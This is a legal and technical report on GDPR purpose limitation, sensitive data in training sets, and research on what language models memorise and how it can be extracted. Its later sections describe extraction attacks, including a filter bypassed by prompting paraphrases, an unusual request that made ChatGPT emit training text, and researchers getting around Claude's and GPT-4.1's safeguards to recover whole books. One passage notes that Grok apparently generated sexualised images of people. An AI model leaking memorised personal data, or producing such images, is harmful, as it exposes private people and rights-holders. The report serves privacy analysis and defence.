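Article 6(4) lists five factors: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. It does not rank them, and a controller may have to consider others. The table applies the five factors to Marta Lind's chats, to a social network on which she has posted publicly since 2012, and to an AI agent that reads a friend's e-mail, including her messages to that friend.

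| Factor | Public posts since 2012 | Chats with an assistant | Messages that an agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Weak: she posted so that people could read her | Closer: the chats show where the assistant fails | Weak: the agent opens the inbox to carry out a task |
| Context | Public, on a service where she has an account | Private, with a provider she chose | Private, with a provider she never dealt with |
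| Nature of the data | Mostly everyday remarks, some of them sensitive | Often health, money or family | Whatever people write in confidence |
| Possible consequences | The model repeats an old remark out of context | The model reveals something she told no one else | The model reveals something she told one friend |
| Safeguards | Removing names, an opt-out | Removing names, an opt-out or a request for consent | Removing names; the friend's opt-out is not hers |

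For the social network, much depends on the date of each post. If it announced in 2024 that it would train on public posts, CNIL's exemption covers what Marta Lind wrote after the notice, but her earlier posts have to pass the compatibility test. Her 2012 posts are the hardest to justify, because the link between their original purpose and training is weak and people then did not expect their posts to be used to train language models. In the network's favour, she chose to post publicly, most of the content is harmless, and the network can remove names. Recent posts would probably pass even without the exemption, but the old ones might not.

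The Irish Data Protection Commission has intervened against this kind of reuse, but without settling that question. Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, the social network X used its European users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's group of language models. The Commission applied urgently to the Irish High Court, using a power it had never used before. On 8 August X agreed to suspend the processing, as the Commission announced in *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The proceedings ended a month later, when X agreed to keep to its undertaking permanently, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X*.

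The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into the lawfulness and transparency of using public posts to train Grok. X has given an undertaking, but the Commission does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether a network may train on its users' posts. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry in February 2026 into sexualised images of people that Grok appears to have generated.

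For the chats, the provider's notice matters most. If the provider told Marta Lind about the training when she signed up, CNIL would not require a compatibility test. If it began training years later, it would have to run one for the older chats, and its best argument would be the link between the original purpose and training. That argument is good if the provider uses the chats to correct the assistant she uses, but weaker if it uses them to build a new general model for other customers. In both cases, the sensitivity of what people type counts against the provider.

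A user's chats also contain other people's data. She may ask the assistant for advice about her brother's divorce. CNIL exempts from the compatibility test any purpose that the controller has brought to the data subjects' attention, but her brother has seen no notice. The provider could argue that nobody can contact everyone whom users mention, but that argument concerns the duty to inform and does not bring training closer to the reason she mentioned him. The provider still seems to need the test for people like him, though it has no reliable way of separating their data from hers.

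### Private messages and the Irish statement of December 2026

An agent makes this problem much larger because an inbox consists mostly of what other people wrote. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CNIL and a French advisory council on digital technology noted in July 2026 that an agent's persistent memory and access to outside data may affect how purpose limitation applies. All five factors count against training on messages from other people. Marta Lind wrote to a friend, has no relationship with the provider, and cannot switch off a setting in her friend's account.

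In November 2026 the Irish authority asked X to stop training on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, and called the practice a serious concern. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, X confirmed that it had suspended this use. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes the halt as provisional.

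On 4 December the Data Protection Commission went further, stating that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. It did not name the companies that had dropped such plans, but it promised to ensure they kept their word and to take regulatory action if necessary.

The Commission did not specify which article the training would breach, which matters if a company hopes to cure the breach with its user's consent. A user can consent only for herself, not for the friends, colleagues and doctors who write to her, so her consent should not be enough under either the reasoning of Article 6(4) or the balancing test.

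In its statement, the Commission gave e-mail and direct messages as its examples of private communications, so Marta Lind's chats with her own assistant appear to fall outside it. For other training, the Commission reminded people of their right to opt out. The statement covers only training, so an agent may still read her messages to carry out a task for her friend. The Commission continues to assess other issues that agents raise. Several companies have made commitments to it on sensitive data, such as health information, and talks on the subject continue.

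### How precise a purpose has to be

Purpose limitation can restrict a company only if the company's stated purpose rules something out. Stating such a purpose is easy for a system with one use. CNIL gives the example of an organisation that collects photos of trains with people on board, to train software that measures how crowded the trains are. The purpose of the training follows from that use, although the organisation must still analyse development and use separately, with a legal basis and retention period for each. A general-purpose model has no single use from which to derive a training purpose.

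CNIL says the developer must state the type of system and its reasonably foreseeable capabilities. It accepts "a large language model" as a type if the developer adds what the model will be able to do, such as answering questions, drafting letters and code, translating, summarising and classifying text. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because this omits the capabilities, and "development and improvement of an AI system" because this omits both. As good practice, it recommends that developers also name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions excluded by design, and the conditions of use.

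The European Data Protection Board takes a similar view. It expects "a certain degree of detail", including the type of model, its expected functions and whatever the developer already knows about its use, such as whether the model is for sale or for in-house use. It declines to give a general rule on whether development and deployment are separate purposes, and leaves the authorities to decide case by case.

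If a company trains a model to offer a chatbot and then offers it, training and deployment plausibly serve one purpose. If a customer later uses the same model to rank job applicants, it is hard to call that part of the original purpose. If the weights still contain personal data, the customer would be processing the data for a purpose that nobody stated when the developer collected them.

Critics go further and argue that "training AI" is not a purpose at all, because it describes a technique, like "storing data in a database", rather than a reason for wanting the data, and the result can be used for nearly anything. CNIL comes close to conceding this when it discusses statistics, where it treats machine learning as a means and not an end. Yet its example of a suitable purpose for a language model covers most of what anyone does with written text and ends with "etc.", so it excludes very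 little. Such a broad purpose also weakens data minimisation, since almost any text is useful for a model that should be able to discuss anything.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have proposed a purpose limitation for models. Whoever trains a model would have to fix its purpose, and nobody could use the model for anything else. This would prevent, for example, an insurer from using a model that researchers had trained to predict illness from patients' data. The limitation would apply even where the model no longer contains any personal data, a case the GDPR does not cover. The proposal suits models with a narrow function. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to either give up most uses or declare a purpose as broad as the ones CNIL accepts today. A developer that publishes its model's weights also could not control how the people who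 download them use the model.

One argument for CNIL's approach is that a developer cannot list uses its customers have not yet thought of. Those customers are responsible for their own purposes, and CNIL asks developers to remind them of this. A list of capabilities also limits the developer to some extent. If a developer announced translation and summaries, then used the same corpus to train a system that infers people's age from their writing, it would have to justify the new purpose. But this depends on authorities holding developers to their lists.

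A developer that scrapes widely may also not know what it has collected. The Board concedes this in its draft guidelines, as privacyworld.blog points out, but still expects precise collection criteria beforehand. The blog argues that the Board should have explained what accountability means for a controller that does not know what it has collected.

The EU's AI Act may also loosen purpose limitation. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, argues that exceptions in Article 10, which deals with training data, weaken the rule where people most need it (Lawgent, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten*, 2026).

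### Whether commercial training counts as research

Many developers would like to use the exception in Article 5(1)(b). Under it, further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics, or for archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies suitable safeguards such as pseudonymisation. A controller that qualifies does not have to assess the five factors, but it still needs a legal basis.

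CNIL does not accept that training a language model is a statistical purpose, even though the result is a statistical model of text. For a statistical purpose, the controller must seek only aggregated, anonymous figures and may not base decisions on them, whereas a developer trains to obtain the model.

Scientific research is a wider category. CNIL often presumes it for universities and publicly funded projects. A private company should in principle meet five criteria, which CNIL bases on the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, a standard reference for measuring research: the work must aim at new results, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a planned scientific method, and produce results that others can reproduce or transfer to a wider field. A commercial laboratory could show uncertainty and planning for almost any large training run, but would find it harder to show reproducibility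 if it keeps its data and methods secret. The developers of the open Swiss model Apertus, who documented their data pipeline in detail, would have a much better claim.

The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on research, published in April 2026, set out six factors for identifying research. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026) explains that authorities can presume a project is research if it meets all six, and that otherwise the controller has to justify the label. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines*, profit-making research can qualify, but internal analysis that serves only marketing cannot. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the Board also expects the original legal basis to suit the research.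 That is stricter than Recital 50, which would let the original basis carry over to any compatible use.

A company could claim the presumption of compatibility for an experiment, such as one testing whether models can learn from less data, if it publishes the result. CNIL gives a similar example. The company would struggle to claim the presumption for a model it sells. The lawyers at privacyworld.blog, discussing the duty to inform people, state that commercial model training serves neither research nor statistics. According to Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, even a company that starts with real research loses the presumption if the project shifts towards commercial use, and must then run the compatibility test.

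Purpose limitation also applies when datasets pass from universities to companies. Suppose a university collects Marta Lind's forum post for a study of how patients describe pain, and a company later asks for the corpus to train a commercial model. Under CNIL's guidance, the university may share the corpus only if it has anonymised the data or the new use passes the compatibility test. The company needs its own legal basis, must inform the people in the corpus, and cannot rely on the GDPR's exemptions for researchers.

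## Sensitive data swept up in training sets

A developer with a legal basis and a compatible purpose may still be barred from using some of the data it has collected. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, medical treatment or the defence of legal claims. The category covers data about health, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, racial or ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

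Article 9 of the GDPR is much harder for developers to satisfy than Article 6 because legitimate interest is not among its exceptions. Developers need one of those exceptions as well as a legal basis under Article 6, and Article 9 has no general balancing test under which a model's usefulness and good safeguards could justify processing sensitive data.

### The case against web-scale training

Taken literally, Article 9 seems to forbid training on the open web, because a scraped corpus will always contain special-category data. The Court of Justice has defined the categories broadly and held that one sensitive item can bring a whole collection under the prohibition. If no exception covers everyone in the corpus, the developer may not process any of it, even if it passes the balancing test.

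Developers can hardly deny that their training sets contain sensitive data. In the Meta case, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne was certain that the training data included it, even though Meta removed names and other direct identifiers from users' posts. The European Data Protection Board accepts in its draft guidelines on scraping that some sensitive data will probably get past a developer's safeguards.

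The broad definition of special-category data comes from case C-184/20, which the Court of Justice decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an authority published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it amounts to processing special-category data. In October 2024, in case C-21/23, it applied the same idea to online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, which are health data if someone could deduce the customer's or another person's state of health from them. On this reading, if Marta Lind's brother posts that he drove her to a dialysis clinic, his post contains data about her health.

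In Case C-252/21, on Meta's linking of outside data to Facebook accounts, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it collected medical details only because it wanted examples of good English. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Under this rule, Marta Lind's post alone would bring a corpus of 5 billion documents under the prohibition.

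A developer could try to filter out the sensitive data as it arrives, but no filter can catch every sentence from which someone's religion or illness could be deduced, and the broader the category, the more a filter misses. A stronger argument is that Meta was attaching the data to identified accounts, whereas a developer that trains a language model does not sort its documents by person. The Court's wording refers to collecting, linking and using data, so a later court could limit it to companies that do all three. The Cologne judges also stressed how different the facts were, but they still accepted that Meta's mixed training set fell within Article 9(1).

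### Data that people made public themselves

Most of the ten exceptions do not help a commercial developer. It cannot ask everyone on the web for explicit consent, and the exception for scientific research needs a basis in EU or national law. But the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public" might cover a large part of the web.

In C-252/21 the Court interpreted this exception strictly. It covers only data about the person who published it, and that person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website about an illness does not meet this test. Typing something into a website meets it only if the user knowingly chose settings that show the entry to an unlimited number of people. If the site offers no such settings, it must have expressly told the user that anyone with access to the site could see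 the entry, and the user must have explicitly agreed to this before making it.

The Cologne court found that users' public posts about themselves meet this test. In its view, an average user who makes a post public must know that anyone can read it and that search engines can find it.

Whether the exception covers Marta Lind's forum post depends on the forum. If the forum let her choose whether members or everyone could read the post, and she chose everyone, the exception very probably applies. If it gave her no choice and was open to the web, she may have thought only a few other members would read the post. The developer would then have to show that the forum had told her anyone could read it and that she had agreed. A crawler stores the page either way but doesn't record what she saw when she signed up, so the developer has no practical way to tell which posts qualify.

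Where the exception applies, it lifts only the prohibition in Article 9. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, stresses that sensitive data keeps some protection even after it is public, and that data minimisation still applies. Processing the post would also have to pass the balancing test.

The exception does not cover what people write about each other. The brother's post about the clinic falls outside it because he cannot waive his sister's protection. The Cologne judges accepted this, so for third parties they relied instead on a ruling about search engines, which the European Data Protection Board has since used as well.

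### What a ruling on search engines can justify

In 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *GC and Others* (C-136/17) that the prohibition on processing sensitive data also binds search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared in searches for their names, and the French authority, CNIL, had refused to act against the company. Under the ruling, the operator's duty begins when a person asks it to remove a link, so it does not have to check every page before indexing it. It must then generally remove a link to sensitive data unless, for instance, the person manifestly made the data public or the link is strictly necessary for people's freedom of information.

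The ruling also covers reports of legal proceedings against a person, which the Court treated as data on offences. If the 2012 case was against Marta Lind and the court report no longer reflects how it ended, she has a good claim to have a search engine remove the links.

A search engine that had to vet every page in advance could hardly operate, and developers can make the same argument about training. The Board accepts a cautious version of it. In its draft guidelines, it considers that the ruling can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects only incidentally, despite measures to prevent it. The developer must be able to demonstrate four things:

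- (a) Its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
- (b) It processes special-category data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
- (c) It is difficult or impossible to assess how much of this data the corpus contains, and therefore to prevent its collection.
- (d) The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to keep the data from spreading.

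The measures under (d) extend over the whole life of the model:

| Stage | What the Board expects | Effect on Marta Lind's post |
|---|---|---|
| Before scraping | Precise criteria, filters, and no sites that structurally contain sensitive data | The developer should skip a patients' forum, but may scrape a gardening forum where she once mentioned her illness |
| After scraping | Immediate deletion of sensitive data that the developer identifies, including after a plausible request | She can have the post deleted from the dataset, if she knows it is there |
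| Development | Protection against extraction, tests and output filters | The model should not reproduce the post |
| Use | Constant monitoring, quick blocking and, in the longer term, unlearning | If an answer reveals her illness, the developer must block such answers |

*Caught in the web*, a note on the draft by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that a developer that collects sensitive data intentionally needs one of the listed exceptions, while residual processing is not necessarily unlawful without one. A company that scrapes a patients' forum because it wants its model to discuss symptoms is collecting sensitive data intentionally, so it cannot claim that the processing is residual.

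The comparison with search engines has a weakness, according to privacyworld.blog. A search engine can always undo the harm to one person by removing the link, and she can check that it has gone, but a developer cannot remove one person's data from a trained model. The blog argues that the Board has therefore adopted the Court's flexibility without the possibility of removal that justified it. The request is also harder to make. Marta Lind can search for her own name and see the links, but she cannot inspect a training corpus, and a model that omits her illness from one answer may mention it when someone words the question differently.

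The Board could reply that it asks more of developers than the Court asked of Google, which did not have to filter anything in advance. The Board also warns that the ruling is not a general exemption from Article 9. But it does not specify in its draft which similarities to a search engine matter, and the ability to comply with a person's request seems to be the most important.

### The Cologne court's prohibition on request

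The Cologne judges drew a broader conclusion from the same ruling. They held that, where a company trains on posts without targeting sensitive data, Article 9's prohibition on using third parties' data needs "activation" by a request from the person concerned to remove their data from the post or the training set. The Board's draft instead requires developers to filter beforehand and delete without being asked.

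The judges acknowledged that the Court of Justice had refused to make Article 9 depend on a company's aims. They supported their narrower reading with the EU's AI Act, which sets the goal of a leading role in trustworthy AI and recognises that generative models need vast amounts of data. The legislature knew that developers scrape the web but wrote no exception for the sensitive data they sweep up, so the judges inferred that it did not regard such training as unlawful. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the reasoning compelling and warns that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible.

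The inference is weak, because a legislature that writes no exception may have left the prohibition in place. The judges also cited Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data deliberately, as evidence that the legislature had Article 9 in mind. But a legislature that makes an exception for one case presumably wants the rule to apply in the others. Under Article 2(7), the act also does not affect the GDPR. The warning about the consequences is serious, but it is mainly an argument for changing the law.

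The court was not certain, but it could not refer the question to the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings, so it left that to a full trial. In heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the lawyer Valentino Halim welcomed the decision but doubted that the outcome of a referral was predictable.

Under this rule, Marta Lind has no protection against her brother's post until she learns about it and makes the request that triggers the prohibition. If she finds out after training, her request comes too late for that model, because Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, as the judges conceded.

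### The proposed exception in Article 9(2)(k)

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes its three steps: a developer must try to avoid collecting special-category data, delete any it finds, and, if deletion would take disproportionate effort, protect the data so that it does not appear in outputs or reach third parties. The exception would not apply where the developer needs the sensitive data, and the developer would still need a legal basis under Article 6. A separate proposal, Article 4a of the AI Act, covers developers who deliberately use such data to detect and correct bias.

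The member states' governments, in the Council of the EU, narrowed the exception. According to ztfr.eu, by mid-2026 the Council's draft covered only data that remained incidentally and residually, and let a developer skip deletion only where it was impossible or manifestly disproportionate. It also required regular checks of the safeguards and documentation over the system's whole life. Under the position the Council agreed on 21 October, a company must delete the sensitive data it finds or, if this is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

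The wording could still change, since the European Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

Under the exception, a developer's legal duty to Marta Lind would depend on what engineers can do at the time. The developer would have to delete her post from the dataset, where engineers can find it, but would only have to keep her illness out of the model's answers, because engineers cannot find and delete it in the weights. The duty would become stricter as the technology improved. The Board's draft guidelines follow the same logic by naming unlearning as a possible alternative to filters once it can guarantee deletion.

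Much would depend on what "impossible" means. A developer can always retrain the model from scratch without the post, so on a strict reading deletion is never technically impossible, and a single forum post could force a company to repeat an entire training run. The governments can hardly have wanted that, so "impossible" probably includes "far too expensive", as the mid-2026 draft made explicit. But this reading would discourage companies from making data cheap to remove, because a company that did so would have to remove the post, while a competitor that had not could rely on a filter.

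The duty to delete also arises only when a developer finds sensitive data, which favours developers who do not look hard. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep third parties from accessing what they contain. If the model has memorised Marta Lind's post, the exception would probably not cover the release.

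## What models memorise and what can be extracted from them

Both the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines and the proposed exception for sensitive data accept, as a fallback, keeping a person's data out of a model's answers. How hard this is depends on what the model retained from training. Nobody can recover most of a model's training text from its weights, but models can reproduce some passages word for word. A model can also output a true statement about Marta Lind without having retained anything about her.

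### Four notions that are easy to confuse

People use the word "memorisation" loosely, for at least four things:

- Verbatim memorisation means that a model can reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, or nearly so.
- Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that one text made: how much better the model predicts the text than it would have if the text had been missing from its training data.
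- Knowledge of a fact means that the model connects a person with a fact and can state it in any wording.
- Inference is a guess from context, which needs no memory of the person at all.

Researchers test for verbatim memorisation using passages they know were in the training data. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) splits each passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually 50 tokens each, or about 38 words. The passage is "discoverably extractable" if the model, given the prefix, generates exactly the suffix. In the common form of the test, the model always continues with its most probable token (greedy decoding). The court report about Marta Lind would count as extractable only if the model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

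*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version, which counts a continuation as near-verbatim if it is at most ε edits from the true suffix. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. With ε = 0, only exact copies count, while ε = 5 also allows a copy of the court report that has "Tuesday" instead of "Monday".

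Extraction is narrower than memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses "extraction" for reconstructing training data in a model's output, and "memorisation" for reconstructing it from the model by any means. Extracting a long, distinctive passage proves memorisation, because the passage can only have come from the weights.

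Counterfactual memorisation compares models that saw a text x with models that did not:

mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in the training data] − E[M(f, x) | x not in the training data]

Here f is a model, M(f, x) measures how well it predicts x, for instance the share of tokens it gets right, and E is the average over many models, each trained on a different random selection of the data. Suppose the models that saw Marta Lind's forum post predict 48% of its tokens correctly on average, and the others 45%. The counterfactual memorisation of the post is then three percentage points, even if none of the models can recite it. By contrast, any large model can recite a famous Bible verse, but leaving out one web page that quotes it changes nothing. This measure comes closest to what a person might mean by the effect of her data on a model, but it requires training many models, which no developer will do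 at commercial scale.

A model can know a fact regardless of how it is worded. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) represents a fact as a triple (h, p, v) of person, property and value, such as (Marta Lind, appeared in, court). The model has learned the triple if someone can recover it from the model's answers. According to Staufer, models have trouble with people who appear rarely in the data because they tend to lump them together and lose their distinguishing details.

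What the person asking already knows also matters. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a personal detail verbatim memorised if the model produces it when given the text that preceded it in training, and associatively memorised if the model produces it when given something about the person it belongs to, such as a name. They call it extractable if the model produces it in reply to a general request that mentions nobody. A stranger who knows only Marta Lind's name can exploit associative memorisation, but would need the text that came before the detail to exploit verbatim memorisation.

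Models can also infer personal traits from the text they are given, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from memorisation. If someone pastes in ten of Marta Lind's messages that mention hospital appointments and a low-salt diet, a model may guess that she has kidney disease, even if its training data contained nothing about her. Removing her data from a training corpus would not prevent such guesses. Makhlouf and colleagues found that models with more training text generally guessed better. Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion, though the two also differ in other ways.

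### The probability of extraction

Chatbots do not usually pick the most probable token every time. They draw at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. If the suffix consists of the tokens z₁ to zₖ, the probability of generating it in one query is

p = P(z₁ | prefix) × P(z₂ | prefix, z₁) × … × P(zₖ | prefix, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)

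The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Cooper and colleagues (2025) note that a model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90% will produce all 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. They treat anything above 0.1% as a successful extraction, since a model almost never gives that much probability to a passage of this length unless it has memorised the text.

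One query fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a chance c, someone needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

queries. For an even chance at p = 0.001, this gives log 0.5 / log 0.999, or 693 queries.

| Probability per query | Queries for an even chance | Queries for a 95% chance |
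|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a passage each time it is asked, a single curious neighbour is very unlikely to see it. But if a million people each ask once, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 63%. Hayes and colleagues note that attackers can often verify phone and credit card numbers outside the model, so an attacker who gets the right number once in many tries may do as much harm as one who gets it immediately. They decline to name an acceptable level of risk, because a stock phrase and a private address call for different limits. A provider that knows how many queries an attacker can make could cap the number of queries.

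### Why a failed extraction does not show absence

Suppose Marta Lind asks a chatbot about her illness 1,000 times and it never reveals the illness. A passage with a 0.003 probability of appearing in each response would still be absent from all 1,000 about 5% of the time, so her result cannot rule out a probability of that size, and it provides almost no evidence against a probability of one in a million.

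A single greedy query misses much of what a model can reproduce. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage that a model reproduces 16.2% of the time under random sampling but never under greedy decoding, which always takes the model's first choice for the next token. At the 37th token of the suffix, the correct token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding left the original text and never returned to it. They then tested 10,000 examples from the Enron collection, the published e-mails of a collapsed American energy company, on models from Pythia, a family of open research models whose training data included those e-mails. The version with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of the examples with greedy decoding and about 9% with enough random queries. For the version with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and about 16%.

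Counting only exact copies also understates how much a model has memorised. In OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cooper and colleagues (2026) could extract 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested when they counted only exact copies, and 2.57% when they included near copies. For some passages, in this or other models, including near copies raised the probability of extraction from zero to over 85%. Searching the output for the exact wording of those passages would wrongly suggest that the model had not retained them, because it reproduced them with a word or two changed.

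How much text can be extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that 50 tokens of context were enough to extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, while 800 tokens extracted nearly 80% from the same model. A short question may therefore get nothing from a model that would reproduce the rest of a text if given a page of it.

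A commercial chatbot may refuse to reproduce a memorised passage, or a filter may block the answer, even though the passage is still in the weights. These safeguards can be incomplete. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which researchers got around a filter that perfectly blocked exact copies by making the model restate the same content in slightly different form.

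Hayes and colleagues also show that greedy tests can overstate what ordinary users see. With the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia, a user would need more than 17 queries per example before the share of examples with an even chance of appearing matched the greedy rate. So a developer could fairly say that a memorised passage will seldom surface in normal use, even though the model still contains it.

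Researchers also have to rule out the possibility that a model produced a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron examples with e-mails that were not in the model's training data. Even after 500,000 queries, only 0.3% of these e-mails had a 90% chance of appearing, against 4.4% of the training examples. Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check with books published after Meta had finished training its Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the 0.1% threshold.

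### What makes a model memorise

The basic causes of memorisation have been known since 2022, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured it across models. They gave models between 50 and 500 tokens of a training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. Memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times a text appeared in the training data and the length of the prompt. Later work has confirmed all three findings and added figures for personal details.

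Makhlouf and colleagues compared Pythia models that share the same training data and differ only in their number of weights. In 5,000 queries with no real e-mail text in the prompt, the model with 160 million weights produced 6 real e-mail addresses on average, while the model with 1.4 billion, about nine times as large, produced 263.

On repetition, they counted how often each e-mail address and phone number from the Enron e-mails occurred in the training data, then checked which ones any of seven models had produced in 315,000 outputs:

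| Occurrences in the training data | E-mail addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phone numbers: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phone numbers: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The share of addresses recovered is nearly flat up to about a dozen occurrences and then rises steeply. The models produced three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once. Addresses that occurred 14 times or more made up a fifth of the total but 83% of those recovered. The largest of the models has only 6 billion weights, and today's commercial models are likely to retain more, so the rise with repetition is a better guide to them than the exact recovery rates.

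Work since 2025 has shown that these three causes leave a lot unexplained. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's novel *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. Meta's newer models generally retained more of a given book than its older models of similar size. A larger model can even retain less of a particular work than a smaller one. Pythia with 12 billion weights retained slightly more of the novel *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama, measured by passages that the model reproduces at least half the time, though both figures were below 0.3%. The developer's training choices clearly matter, but outsiders can rarely tell which choice caused the difference.

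### Extraction from GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered word-for-word passages containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They did this only by sending queries and reading the answers, without access to the model's weights (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*).

Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with a commercial product, ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation rather than simply continue a text as GPT-2 did, but an unusual request made it output training text instead. OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the output with a large collection of web text that probably overlapped with that data. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. A match of that length is extremely unlikely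 by chance, and later researchers have accepted it as proof.

The most thorough measurements of memorisation in open-weight models concern books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books on which several developers had trained. They slid a 100-token window through each book and computed the probability that a model, given the first half of the window, would reproduce the second. Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and of George Orwell's *1984*. It would produce the exact words at least half the time for 43% of the *Harry Potter* text, and it generated a near-perfect copy of the whole book from a few words of the first chapter.

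This was not visible in the same model's average across random passages from Books3, of which it had memorised only about 0.6%. A rate below 1% for a developer's whole corpus therefore does not show whether the model has memorised Marta Lind's data, because each text has to be tested separately.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open-weight models lack, but these did not prevent extraction either. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to recover 13 books from four products, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, the best attempts recovered 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter.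 The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied without this.

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the settings differed between models. Most attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and all four models now have successors. The experiment does show that a refusal is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the plain request but had memorised almost the entire text of four books.

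Popular books such as *Harry Potter* are the extreme case of memorisation because the web is full of copies, excerpts and quotations from them. Almost nothing about a private person is repeated on that scale, so a model's ability to recite *Harry Potter* isn't evidence that it can recite a stranger's forum posts.

### Personal details, and whether a correct guess counts

Estimates of how often models reproduce personal details vary widely. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) hand-checked 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each detail. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly. It reproduced nearly 20% of the e-mail addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers.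 Even the smallest model tested, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of the details.

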